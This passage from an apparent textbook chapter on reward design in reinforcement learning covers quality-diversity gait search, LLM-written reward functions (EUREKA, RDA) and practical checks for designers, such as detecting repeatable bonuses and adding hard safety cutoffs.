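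When the researchers damaged the real robot, for example by removing part of a leg, it first tried the gait with the highest predicted speed. If that gait worked badly, the program lowered the predicted speeds of similar gaits and tried a different kind. It stopped when it found a gait at least 90 per cent as fast as the highest speed still predicted for any other. The robot found a way to walk within two minutes, without first working out what was broken.

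This approach requires a very large number of simulated trials, and the designer still has to choose which differences between behaviors count. A collection sorted by foot contacts may hold thousands of gaits that all carry the body at the same height, so none of them would help the robot get under a low table.

More recent methods replace the collection with a single neural network. In *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024), Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues train a policy that receives a description of the desired behaviour. Training maximises the task reward while requiring the behaviour to match the description. The policy did better than other quality-diversity methods on six simulated movement tasks, and its range of skills helped it adapt to five changed environments.

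### Letting language models revise the reward

A program can also search for a good reward function. In *EUREKA*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the code for a simulated environment and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained an agent on each. GPT-4 then received the best function, along with numbers showing how the values of its parts had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search ran for five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, producing up to 400 reward functions.

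The system matched or beat the expert-written reward functions on 24 of 29 tasks, the same 29 that Lee and colleagues later used for HEPO. It did so partly because it searched through many candidates, while each expert function was a single finished design. Feedback on the separate parts of the reward also helped. When GPT-4 received only the task score, average performance on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

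Many of the resulting functions differed greatly from the experts'. A few tended to give high rewards where the expert function gave low ones, yet they produced much better agents. Searching over reward functions can therefore remove some of the designer's assumptions about which steps are useful.

The search still depends on the task score, which can omit things people care about. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues let a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running and had GPT-4 revise the reward accordingly. The humanoid's speed fell from 7.53 to 5.58, but 15 of 20 people preferred its new, more stable gait.

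Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, automated this kind of criticism. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to divide an instruction into subtasks, watch videos of the trained agent and revise the reward where the agent departs from the instruction. They compared it with Eureka on 12 tasks for a robot arm and four for a humanoid. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored how closely each agent followed its instruction:

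| Tasks | Measure | Eureka | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | task success | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Robot arm | following the instruction | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Humanoid | task success | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | following the instruction | 0.47 | 0.70 |

In one task, the humanoid had to walk behind a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. It threw the package there when trained with Eureka's reward, and pushed it with its torso when trained with an early RDA reward. RDA then made the reward for moving the package depend on contact with both hands, much like the bonuses that language models earn only for correct answers.

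This makes the reward more regulative. Throwing the package is a fault if it is fragile, but might be a welcome discovery if the designer only wants it moved. RDA takes the instruction as the standard, so an instruction that describes a method will restrict the agent to that method. The new rewards can also hinder the task. Lee and colleagues found that in a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it.

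Both systems must train an agent for every reward function they test. RDA's results also depend on a model's judgement of videos, which was not checked against human judgement in the main comparison.

### Questions for the designer

Before adding step rewards, a designer can measure how often an untrained policy reaches the goal. Vasan and colleagues' threshold of ten successes in 20,000 steps can serve as a rough guide. If successes are rarer, the designer can first try a different time limit, starting positions closer to the goal or hindsight relabelling. These change what the agent experiences without rewarding it for steps the designer chose.

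If step rewards are still necessary, the designer can check whether the agent can collect the same bonus twice. This means adding up the bonuses along a loop that returns to its starting point. Standing still is the shortest loop, so the check also detects the arm that holds its brick forever. If the total is positive, the designer can give each bonus only once or subtract it when the agent goes back.

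Next, the designer can check whether a good solution they didn't foresee would lose reward. Nobody can list all such solutions, but the designer can ask a colleague for a few unusual ones, or take some from a quality-diversity search, and calculate their returns. For the charging robot, the designer learns before training that the waypoint rewards favour the longer route, and can then fade them out or make them potential-based.

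Finally, to rule out a serious accident that must never happen, the designer needs a safeguard outside the reward function. Other rewards can outweigh a penalty, and a constraint on averages still allows occasional accidents. If the charging robot's room has a staircase, for example, a sensor can cut power to the wheels at the edge, whatever action the policy outputs.
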